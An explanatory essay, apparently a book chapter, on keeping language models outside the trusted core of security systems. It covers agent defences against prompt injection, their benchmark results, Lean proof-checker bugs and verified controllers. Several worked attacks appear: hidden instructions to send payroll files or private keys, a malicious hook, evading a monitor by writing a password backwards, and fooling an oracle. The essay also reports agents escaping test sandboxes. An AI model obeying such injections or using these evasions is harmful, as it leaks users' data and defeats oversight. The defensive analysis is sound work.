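Security systems have always relied on fallible judgement. The officer who read outgoing messages in the ACCAT Guard was part of its TCB, and nobody could prove that the officer would never release the wrong message. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so an attack that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas a trick that fools one officer may not fool another.

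Developers can get better evidence about smaller, specialised models. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and a limited job, and their designers could write exact rules for parts of it. The tools then either proved that the networks followed each rule or found a case that broke it. A company that only needs to sort invoices may be better off with a small classifier than with a general language model, because it can test the classifier on realistic invoices and has less behaviour to check.

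Statistical evidence can also be enough when the required failure rate is modest and nobody is trying to cause failures. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the software met this target, which is a lot of work but feasible.

An even higher failure rate may be acceptable if each failure does little harm. If a model files a million customer messages a year and misfiles 1% of them, a clerk who takes two minutes per mistake will spend about 330 hours a year correcting them. The same error rate would be unacceptable if one wrong decision could empty the company's bank account.

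Sometimes the company can limit the loss. Suppose a model approves refunds, but a separate program rejects any refund above $200 and allows at most 50 a day. An attacker who completely controls the model can then take no more than $10,000 a day. The model is still trusted to send refunds to the right customers, but it is outside the TCB for the policy that limits the daily loss. That policy depends on the separate program, which may need only a few lines of code, and the system it runs on.

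## Experiments with agents that keep the model outside the trusted core

A limit on refunds takes a few lines of code because it concerns one action and one number. An assistant that reads mail, opens files and sends messages can do harm in many more ways, and whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user has just asked for. Since 2025, researchers have designed agents in which a language model proposes actions and a deterministic program, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, decides which ones are carried out. If this works for a given policy, the model is outside that policy's TCB.

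The case for taking the decision away from the model starts with the fact that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of a web page all reach it as one stream of text. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that even the markers separating these parts are text, so an attacker can imitate them. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database executed them. The remedy for SQL injection was to send the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database no longer had to tell them apart.

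Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem that training alone can't make a model separate instructions from data with certainty. They only sketch the proof, and the theorem doesn't indicate how often attacks would succeed. But an operator who wants a guarantee has to get it from outside the model.

### How an email assistant sends a document

Suppose Priya tells her assistant, "Send Dana the document she asks for in her latest email." Dana's email includes a forwarded message from an outsider, Mallory, who has hidden an instruction in it telling any assistant that reads it to send the payroll file to Mallory's address. An ordinary agent can send mail while it reads the email, so if the model follows the instruction, Mallory gets the file.

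CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models and a trusted interpreter, a program that carries out other programs step by step. An assistant built this way would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The first model, the planner, sees Priya's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch Dana's latest email, find the name of the document she wants, open that document, and send it to Dana's address in Priya's address book.
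2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It labels the text untrusted, because outsiders can write to Priya or to Dana.
3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name of a document. The interpreter labels this name untrusted too, since it came from the email.
4. The interpreter opens the document and labels it with the list of people who may read it. It labels Dana's address trusted, because only Priya can change her address book.
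5. Before sending, the interpreter checks two rules. The recipient's address must be trusted, and the recipient must be on the document's list.
6. If both rules hold, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it refuses, or asks Priya.

A value is labeled untrusted if any of the data used to compute it is untrusted, and secret if any of that data is secret.

Mallory's instruction reaches only the second model, which can't send anything even if it follows the instruction. The planner finished the program before either model read the email, and no step in it sends anything to Mallory. At worst, the second model returns the wrong name. If it names the payroll file, the interpreter opens that file but stops at the check, because Dana is not on the list of people who may read it.

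*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of two models to the programmer Simon Willison, who described it in 2023. The paper also describes FIDES, a related design that Costa and colleagues published in 2025. FIDES labels data for trust and secrecy and checks the labels at each tool call. It can hide untrusted text from the planner, which can still pass the text to a tool unread. If the planner needs a fact from the text, a separate model reads it and must answer in a fixed format. If the format allows only yes or no, an attacker can influence one decision but can't supply a new address or instruction.

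### Holding an action until its consequences are visible

CaMeL's interpreter must decide whether to allow an action when the program reaches it, and at that moment an attack can look like ordinary work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is setting up a code project. A guide on the web tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically when someone saves a new version of the code. This hook sends Alice's private key to an attacker, but many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break legitimate work.

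Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it handles all access to Alice's files and the network. The monitor does one of three things with each action that would have an effect outside the virtual machine:

- It refuses the action if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the web address, came from a source that the operator has declared trusted, and the recipient may receive the data.
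- It holds every other action.

Held file changes go into a temporary layer that only the agent can see. A held message waits while the agent receives a stand-in reply and carries on. In Alice's case, the agent installs the hook in the temporary layer and saves a version of the code. The hook then runs and tries to send the key, but the monitor blocks it. An "oracle", which can be a person but was a second language model in the tests, reviews what happened and discards the hook. The monitor can't hold a request that needs an immediate answer, such as fetching a web page, so the oracle has to decide before the monitor sends it.

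Holding actions avoids part of the limit that Schneider found for monitors that can only stop a program. It gives more evidence to whoever decides whether an action is legitimate, but it doesn't settle the question.

### Attack success and completed tasks

Hempel and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four sets of applications. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction. One of the defences was Progent, in which a language model writes rules for the tool calls that each task may need. The table gives their results for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

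| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would otherwise hold | Similar to Kairos with the oracle | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos with the oracle | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. With another model, Qwen3.6-35B, CaMeL again stopped almost all attacks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. Part of this loss occurred because the test included no user. When a rule blocks an action, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it, but in these runs every such request counted as a refusal. With a user available, the agent would complete more tasks but would have to interrupt the user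 for confirmation.

Confirmation doesn't help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. If Priya asks her assistant to "deal with" Dana's email, the planner can't write a useful program until something has read the email. According to Jiang and colleagues, the AgentDyn paper reported that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's 60 open-ended tasks of this kind. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison on AgentDyn for the same reason.

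Kairos kept the agent about as useful as it was without a defence. The gap between 85.1% and 82.7% is about two tasks, and each configuration ran only once. During attacks, the defended agent completed more tasks than the undefended one, which often abandoned the user's request after following an injected instruction. On AgentDyn, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but completed tasks during attacks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often depended on an action that the monitor was still holding.

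Success against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts, as Nasr and colleagues showed with twelve earlier defences. Hempel and colleagues therefore also used AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. This attacker could see only whether each attempt worked, and an attacker who knew the oracle's model and instructions would probably do better.

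The developers made these measurements themselves and did not test the whole system. AgentDojo's tools are simulated objects inside one program, so there was no virtual machine for the monitor to guard. An adapter translated each simulated tool call into the kind of event the monitor would normally receive. The results are therefore evidence about how well Kairos decides, not whether an agent could bypass it. Hempel and colleagues did measure the delay added by the real monitor, which was about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per network request, negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

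### Whether the model really stays outside

For some policies, Kairos still has a model in its TCB. Suppose the policy is that confidential data may go only to authorized recipients. An attacker who controls the oracle's answers can make the monitor release a held message that violates it, so the oracle's weights are in the TCB. In the adaptive tests, the successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's wishes.

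Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume the oracle is benign but fallible, and without relying on it they guarantee only that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. The oracle can't override explicit rules, so an operator can use them to keep some actions out of the oracle's control. They tested without such rules because rules written with knowledge of the attacks would have inflated the results.

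Removing the oracle, a second model, halved the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo but made no measurable difference to attack success. The attacks were fixed, and nobody has measured how much the oracle weakens security against an attacker who knows it well.

Even without the oracle, Kairos relies on the agent's model, because Hempel and colleagues assume that an agent under attack won't disguise secret data. The monitor can't trace how the model turns what it reads into what it writes, so it searches outgoing messages for the secret text, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. It would miss a password written backwards. Suppose a user asks the agent to comment on a public web page. The address is trusted because the user supplied it, and the monitor finds no secret in the text, so it publishes the reversed password. CaMeL's interpreter has an advantage here because it performs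 the steps itself and can label every result, but it works only with agents built around it, whereas Kairos works with an existing agent even if the agent's owner can't change its code.

### Proposals and early prototypes

Some designs that attracted attention in 2026 came with no comparable measurements. One is Trinity, a proposal by Bhattarai and Vu. The model may suggest only actions from a fixed list, such as reading a document or sending an email, and a small program called the Command Gate allows or denies each one. In their example, a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's private login key to an attacker. The model proposes the email, and the gate denies it because the key is confidential and nobody has approved its release.

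They propose four targets for judging an implementation: no tool call that breaks the policy should take effect, the gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions, the agent's success rate should fall by less than 10%, and the median delay for a decision should be below 50 milliseconds. These targets are sensible, but they are not measured results. The tests of CaMeL and Kairos suggest that meeting them all at once will be hard. CaMeL stopped almost every attack but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than half, while Kairos did not reduce that number but let some attacks through.

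In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a kind of operating system for agents that checks each agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions. When an agent starts a tool, the system works out which files and connections the tool needs and has Linux block everything else for the tool and any program it starts. Zou and colleagues argue that the system provides several precise guarantees, but they had not yet checked the arguments by machine or measured the system's speed and security under realistic conditions.

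Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, built and tested a system for agents that write their own new tools. Its central rule is that a new tool never brings new permissions. The agent passed all 33 tasks in the main test suite, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals out of 119. Even if these had been 119 random, independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.5%. Zhang presents the results as describing only the configurations tested.

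### What a short policy checker runs on

The designers' own lists of trusted components are longer than the phrase "small deterministic program" suggests:

| Design | What the designers include in the TCB |
|---|---|
| Trinity | A parser for actions, the policy program, the label checker, the adapters that call tools, and the audit log |
| Kairos | The isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer |
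| Agent libOS | The runtime's managers, the services it connects to, the person who approves actions, the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system |
| AgentKernel | A registry of agents, the agent kernel, three adapters, part of Linux, cryptographic routines, and classifiers based on language models |

Trinity's list covers only the software that Bhattarai and Vu propose to write. That software would still need an operating system and a processor, which also belong to the TCB. Suppose the Command Gate took 2,000 lines and ran on the Ubuntu kernel that Kurmus and colleagues measured in 2012, which had 6.08 million compiled lines. At 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, one would expect one fault in the gate and about 3,000 in the kernel, so proving the gate correct would barely change the total.

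The only part of Linux on AgentKernel's list is eBPF, which enforces the restrictions on tools by running small checking programs inside the kernel. But Linux is monolithic, so a flaw in any driver can let an attacker overwrite those checks, and the rest of the kernel belongs on the list too. Zou and colleagues exclude attacks on the host's kernel from their threat model. They also admit that the TCB is large, that they have not tried to minimise it, and that nobody knows how well its model-based classifiers resist attack.

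How much of this code an attacker can reach depends on where the agent runs. If the agent can run programs on the same Linux system as the checker, one exploitable kernel flaw may be enough to disable the checker. Some commercial tools run the policy checks inside the agent's own process. Zou and colleagues point out that a compromised agent could then alter the rules without attacking the kernel. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who controls that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor or the monitor's file and network code, which are a much smaller target than a whole shared kernel.

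The host is still trusted, however. Kairos uses two Linux file-system features and a general-purpose web proxy. Hempel and colleagues assume, without showing it, that the monitor is small enough to validate. They also assume that nobody escapes from the virtual machine. But in 2026, AI agents under test escaped from environments meant to isolate them, as OpenAI reported that August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

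If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, everything the model reads goes to the company that runs it. Kairos lets this traffic through on the assumption that the company isn't working with the attacker. If the policy is to keep documents secret, that company's computers are part of the TCB, and the user can't inspect them.

### Who writes the policy

The two rules in Priya's example were easy to state because her request was specific and her documents already had lists of permitted readers. Christodorescu and colleagues compare setting rules for an agent with setting permissions on Android, where a developer chooses an app's permissions once, to suit its fixed purpose. An agent has no fixed purpose and no developer who knows what the next request will be. When the user adds a second request, the agent can discard everything it has read and start again with new rules, but then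 it loses its work. If it keeps what it has read, whatever writes the new rules may see an attacker's text.

The systems' rules come from different sources. With Kairos, the operator writes a short file naming the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it, and the oracle judges the cases the file doesn't cover. With Progent, a language model writes the rules. On AgentDyn, where the necessary actions become clear only during the work, agents with Progent completed 6.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% for undefended agents. In CaMeL, the planner writes a program that determines which actions the agent can take. The planner is also a language model, so if the policy is that the assistant does what Priya asked, the planner's weights are in the TCB. The planner is harder to attack than an ordinary agent because it never receives untrusted text, but it can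 still misinterpret her request.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out who should write an agent's limits or how to settle conflicts between organisations' policies. They combine permissions by keeping only those that every part of a task has. This prevents a careless rule from granting too much, but it can also leave the task with too few permissions. If the rule is applied literally, a task that combines a tool that may only read files with one that may only send mail could do neither.

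A monitor can enforce some rules without understanding the request. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examines a "fence", which takes away the agent's tools for sending data as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose an assistant looks up its user's account number and then summarises an email that tells it to open a web address ending in that number. Opening the address would send the number to the attacker who owns the address, but with a fence the monitor refuses to open it.

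Dongol proved in Isabelle, the proof checker used for seL4, that a fence makes any fixed plan secure in the sense that an injection can't help the attacker tell apart two secrets that the task alone wouldn't let them tell apart. The proof applies to a formal model of agents, not to an actual program. It assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that no call bypasses the monitor. The placement of the fence also matters, because if the assistant reads the email and then looks up the account number before giving up its tools, the injected call can happen just before the fence.

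A fence would also stop Priya's assistant from doing its job, which requires sending the document after reading Dana's email. The designer therefore has to allow some sending, with either a more specific rule or a person to approve the message.

User approval can still expose private data if it permits more than the user intended. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the next message, whatever it says. An injected call can use that permission to send private data, and the user's own reply then fails because the permission is gone. Approving the exact text prevents this. PerMIT, which protects agents' long-term memory, asks for approval of exact values, but an approved value stays approved for the same tool. If Priya approves an address for one message and a document for another, the agent may later send that document to that address without asking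 again. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, another proof checker, to verify that untrusted memories can reach sensitive tools only through such approvals, but the proof doesn't cover whether an approval was wise.

### Where to check the agent's actions

Some agents work a web browser by moving the pointer, clicking and typing. A rule about clicks is nearly useless, since the same click can open a menu or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. A request to delete the account must reach the site as one of these messages, whatever the agent clicks, and the site's developers can describe what each message does.

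Most agent defences check calls to named tools. A call such as "send email" specifies the action and the recipient, so rules for it are easy to write. But many agents can write and run their own programs, and a program can open a network connection without calling the email tool. The check is then not always invoked, which was Anderson's complaint about GCOS III in 1972.

Kairos checks at the edge of the virtual machine, where a tool and a home-made program produce the same file operations and network requests. The monitor catches everything that leaves by those routes, but it may be unable to tell a calendar invitation from a payment, because both can appear as a request to a server with some data in it. Hempel and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. An operator could set precise rules for the named tools and broad limits at the edge for everything else. AgentKernel attempts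 something similar by translating its decisions about tools into restrictions that Linux enforces. Someone then has to make sure that the translation is right, and the code that performs it becomes part of the TCB.

### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose that Priya's address book and file permissions are correct, and that Dana is allowed to read both the document she asked for and the draft of an unannounced merger agreement. Mallory's hidden text causes the second model to return the name of the draft. The interpreter sends the draft to Dana because her address is trusted and she is allowed to read it. If Dana then forwards the attachment to Mallory without looking closely, the confidential draft leaves the company even though the interpreter enforced every rule.

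Bhattarai and Vu write that a gate can stop forbidden actions, but someone who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful. Dongol uses an example to show how hard it can be to define a leak. An assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email tells the model to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the assistant does so. This disclosure is unauthorised, but the attacker could have got the same information by requesting a meeting. Under Dongol's definition, it is therefore not a leak, but it would be one if the assistant also sent a password-reset code, which a meeting request would never reveal.

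The definition is convenient because nobody has to list what the agent may disclose. Dongol shows that it can also be too permissive. For example, an assistant might accept one guess at a secret and answer only whether it is right. For any two possible secrets, some guess would tell them apart, so the definition also accepts an injection that reveals the whole secret. A user who relies on each attacker getting only one guess would not accept that disclosure.

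An agent can cause harm without taking any outside action. A hidden instruction can make the assistant falsely tell Priya that Dana has cancelled a contract, and Priya may act on it. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm done by the agent's reply alone, and a monitor for files and messages cannot detect that a summary is false.

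## Small checkers for the output of an untrusted model

A monitor would have to understand a contract to detect a false summary of it, but other claims are much easier to check. If a model claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the model. The same check works for a 600-digit number chosen to be hard to factor. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a useful time, but the computer can multiply two claimed factors in less than a millisecond.

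Even if an attacker writes the model's output, the multiplication still exposes any wrong answer. The model's weights are therefore outside the TCB for the policy that the user accepts no false factorisation, but inside it for availability, because the model may not answer. The checking program must also test every property the user needs. Multiplication alone would accept 1 times 8,051, so the program must reject 1 as a factor, and it must test for primality if the user needs prime factors.

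A small change to a question can make its answer hard to check. Suppose a model proposes a delivery route through 50 towns. A program can confirm that the route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up 50 distances, but it may need a very long search to confirm that no shorter route exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly.

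### Lean's small kernel

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, like Isabelle, which was used for seL4's proofs. A person or a model writes a proof, Lean's automation fills in the routine steps, and a component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel) checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including text from language models, "untrusted search".

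In *Trusted codebase size*, a forum discussion started by Dvořák (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's official kernel had about 20,000 lines of code. He put independent checkers for Lean proofs at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, close to the size of seL4. At 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, the official kernel would be expected to have about ten faults.

Two came to light within a week in July 2026. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. The second let Ramana Kumar publish a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

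The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how the false proof passed. For certain definitions, the kernel generated an auxiliary definition that omitted some of the original's parameters, and it never checked what had been written in their place. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made that version wrongly accept the kind of expression that the proof put there.

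Two checkers with different bugs give less protection against an attacker than against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger both bugs at once, but an attacker can look for a proof that does. The documentation by ammkrn compares external checkers to overlapping circles, where the user trusts only that the overlap contains no fault. Checkers also share faults if they share designs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents an independent checker written in Lean itself, but its developers had ported part of it from the official kernel, so it had the same bug as the kernel.

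Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel bug ready an hour after receiving the report. Users can automatically recheck every old proof with the repaired kernel, but nobody can recheck a large neural network's past decisions that way. Lean's developers (2026) also promised more independent checkers, and by November Lean's public test table listed about three dozen, including variants. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle has had such kernel bugs too.

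### What else a reader of a checked proof trusts

A correct kernel is not enough if another program misreports what the kernel accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof beside the blue marks that normally indicate success. The proof exploited a flaw in a low-level function for cutting up text, not a flaw in the kernel. That function is therefore part of the TCB for a user who relies on the blue marks.

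A proof from a stranger is more dangerous, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. To check such a proof with Lean's *Comparator*, the user writes a file stating the theorem, and the stranger supplies another containing the proof. Comparator processes the stranger's file in a sandbox, checks that it proves the same theorem using only permitted axioms (statements assumed without proof), and then rechecks everything with the kernel. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, which on an ordinary computer puts Linux back in the TCB. A user can avoid relying on the sandbox by obtaining the processed files in another way.

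Most importantly, the formal statement must match what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers, is true. They leave a blank for the answer, expecting "true" or "false", and ask for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. According to Comparator's documentation, a solver can fill it with "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The kernel accepts this proof because it is valid, even though it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

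A larger example came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite, within a finite time. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to find a proof that this can happen, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The proof is for a fluid driven by an outside force, but most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one. Lean's kernel cannot check whether the proved statement is the version a reader has in mind.

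OpenAI also published a written proof, and the Lean check doesn't show that this text is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) first demonstrate the problem with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a correct proof of the same theorem instead of the one the chatbot was given.

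Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One step of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another step differs in both its bound and its argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

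Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any computable problem. Their claim concerns arbitrary texts, so experts can still settle what one particular theorem means. Comparing a short formal statement with its intended meaning is usually far easier for them than checking 166 pages of argument.

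### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from giving the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs had Lean versions, and OpenAI said that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

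OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. OpenAI revised another fourteen, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 had no Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was worried about these unformalised results. He expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

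OpenAI had formalised everything in a smaller release that August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had turned each argument into a Lean certificate. In October the model could evidently produce results faster than anyone put them into a form a small checker could handle, so people had to check them or wait. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

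Even with a complete set of Lean proofs, mathematicians would still have had to work out what to learn from them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had so far gained very little understanding from it.

### Proofs about programs

Small checkers can also check proofs that software is correct, if somebody states what the software should do. In a 2026 presentation, Lean's developers described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The AI then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original.

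The theorem does not guarantee that the compressed version is smaller. A program that copied its input unchanged during both compression and decompression would satisfy it, so the developers also needed the ordinary tests, which the new library passed.

*Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, 2026) describes attacking the resulting program with automatically generated files, and reports two faults that the theorem didn't cover. A 156-byte ZIP file made the program write past the end of a block of memory because of a fault in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that supports every running Lean program. Another file could stop the program from working because it contained a false size, which the part that reads archives didn't check.

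Simpler guarantees need less effort. Web browsers run programs in WebAssembly, a compact format designed so that the browser can check each program before running it. The check ensures, for example, that an instruction for adding whole numbers always receives whole numbers. This check and the memory limits that the browser enforces while the program runs keep a faulty program inside its own memory, even if an untrusted language model wrote it. As with safe Rust, though, a program can pass the check and still do the wrong job.

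### A simple controller behind a complex one

A robot's controller issues many commands a second, none of which comes with a proof. Lui Sha described a way to protect such systems in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that people can verify, and a small program that chooses between them. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but the program switches to the simple one while the simple one can still keep the machine safe.

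Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. A neural network chooses the robot's speed, and the simple controller only applies the brakes. The brakes slow the robot by b = 2 metres per second every second, and it can accelerate by at most a = 1 metre per second every second. The decision program runs every T = 0.1 seconds. At a speed of v = 3 metres per second, the robot needs v²/(2b), or 2.25 metres, to stop.

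Letting the network continue whenever the wall is more than 2.25 metres away would be unsafe, because the network can accelerate for the next tenth of a second. If it does this when the wall is 2.6 metres away, the robot ends up 2.295 metres from the wall, moving at 3.1 metres per second, and needs about 2.40 metres to stop. The robot then hits the wall at about 0.66 metres per second, even though the brakes work perfectly.

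The decision program has to allow for the worst thing the network can do before the next check. It should leave the network in charge only if the distance to the wall is more than

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the robot may cover before the next check, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. At 3 metres per second the total is 2.71 metres. If the robot starts in a safe position, each successful check guarantees that it will have enough room to brake if the next check fails. The argument holds for a network of any size, even if an attacker controls it.

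It does depend on the robot and the floor. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, the robot needs 4.5 metres to stop from the same speed. The distance measurement must also be right. If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images, that network's weights are in the TCB.

Stopping is also unsafe for some machines. An aircraft needs a simple controller that can keep it flying. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the well-understood control rules of the older 747.

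Cao, Mao and colleagues, including Sha, tested the idea with learned controllers in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), using a real four-legged robot and a cart that balances a pole. A neural network kept learning while it controlled each machine. When the machine approached the edge of its safe region, a verified controller based on a physical model took over, and the network also learned from these corrections. The researchers reported that the combination remained safe whether or not the network had learned its task well. The results are encouraging and include physical hardware, but they come from the method's designers and cover two machines with well-understood physics.

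### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend this kind of assurance to AI in general. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

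In the warehouse example, the world model is the equations for braking and acceleration, the specification is that the robot never reaches the wall, and the verification is the argument for the inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification, and to exaggerate them where it can't be exact. Assuming 0.1 seconds of full acceleration is such an exaggeration, because the network will rarely command it.

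Critics object that nobody has an adequate model of people or biology. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail for strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needn't be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting.

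This reply works well for the robot, whose safety doesn't depend on what is in the boxes it carries, but poorly for an AI that designs new drugs. Nobody can list all the ways a new molecule might affect the human body, and a model that allowed for every unknown effect would rule out every molecule. Dalrymple's research programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency looked for applications with better models, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

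A specification can also omit a harm. The robot that never hits a wall may still run over someone's foot. Engineers can add a rule about people, and the definition allows a set of specifications or a probability distribution over several. But they can only add rules for harms they have thought of. This is less of a problem for a machine in a fenced-off area than for an assistant that can send messages to anyone.

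The checker may also become as complex as the task. To verify a plan for an economy, someone would need a model of how millions of people react, and that model might be a large neural network. Proponents can answer that the AI may find a proof while a small program checks it, as in Lean. That keeps the proof search out of the TCB, but the model of how people react stays in it. If that model wrongly predicts that a plan is harmless, the small program will accept a valid proof that the plan is harmless.

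*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, made some progress on uncertain models. It considers a system with several theories of how the world works. The method uses the most pessimistic theory that still fits the evidence reasonably well to limit the estimated risk of an action. The mathematics works only if the true theory is among those considered, and how to build such a safeguard in practice remained an open problem.

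Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs, with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since then. But the specifications were already written, so the results don't show that anyone can write one for the outside world.

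### Which tasks have a small checker

The policy checks on agents' actions described earlier also apply to a model's output, but they determine only whether an action is permitted. The table covers checks on the quality of the work.

| Task | What a small program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step leads to the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one |
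| Writing type-safe code | Values and memory are used according to fixed rules | Whether the program does the right job |
| Controlling a machine within limits | The machine can still reach a safe state | Whether the physical model and sensors are right |
| Giving medical advice | A dose is within the published range | Whether the treatment suits the patient |
| Persuading a reader | Quotations match their sources | Whether the reader is being misled |
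| Choosing a research topic | The budget adds up | Whether the topic is worth studying |

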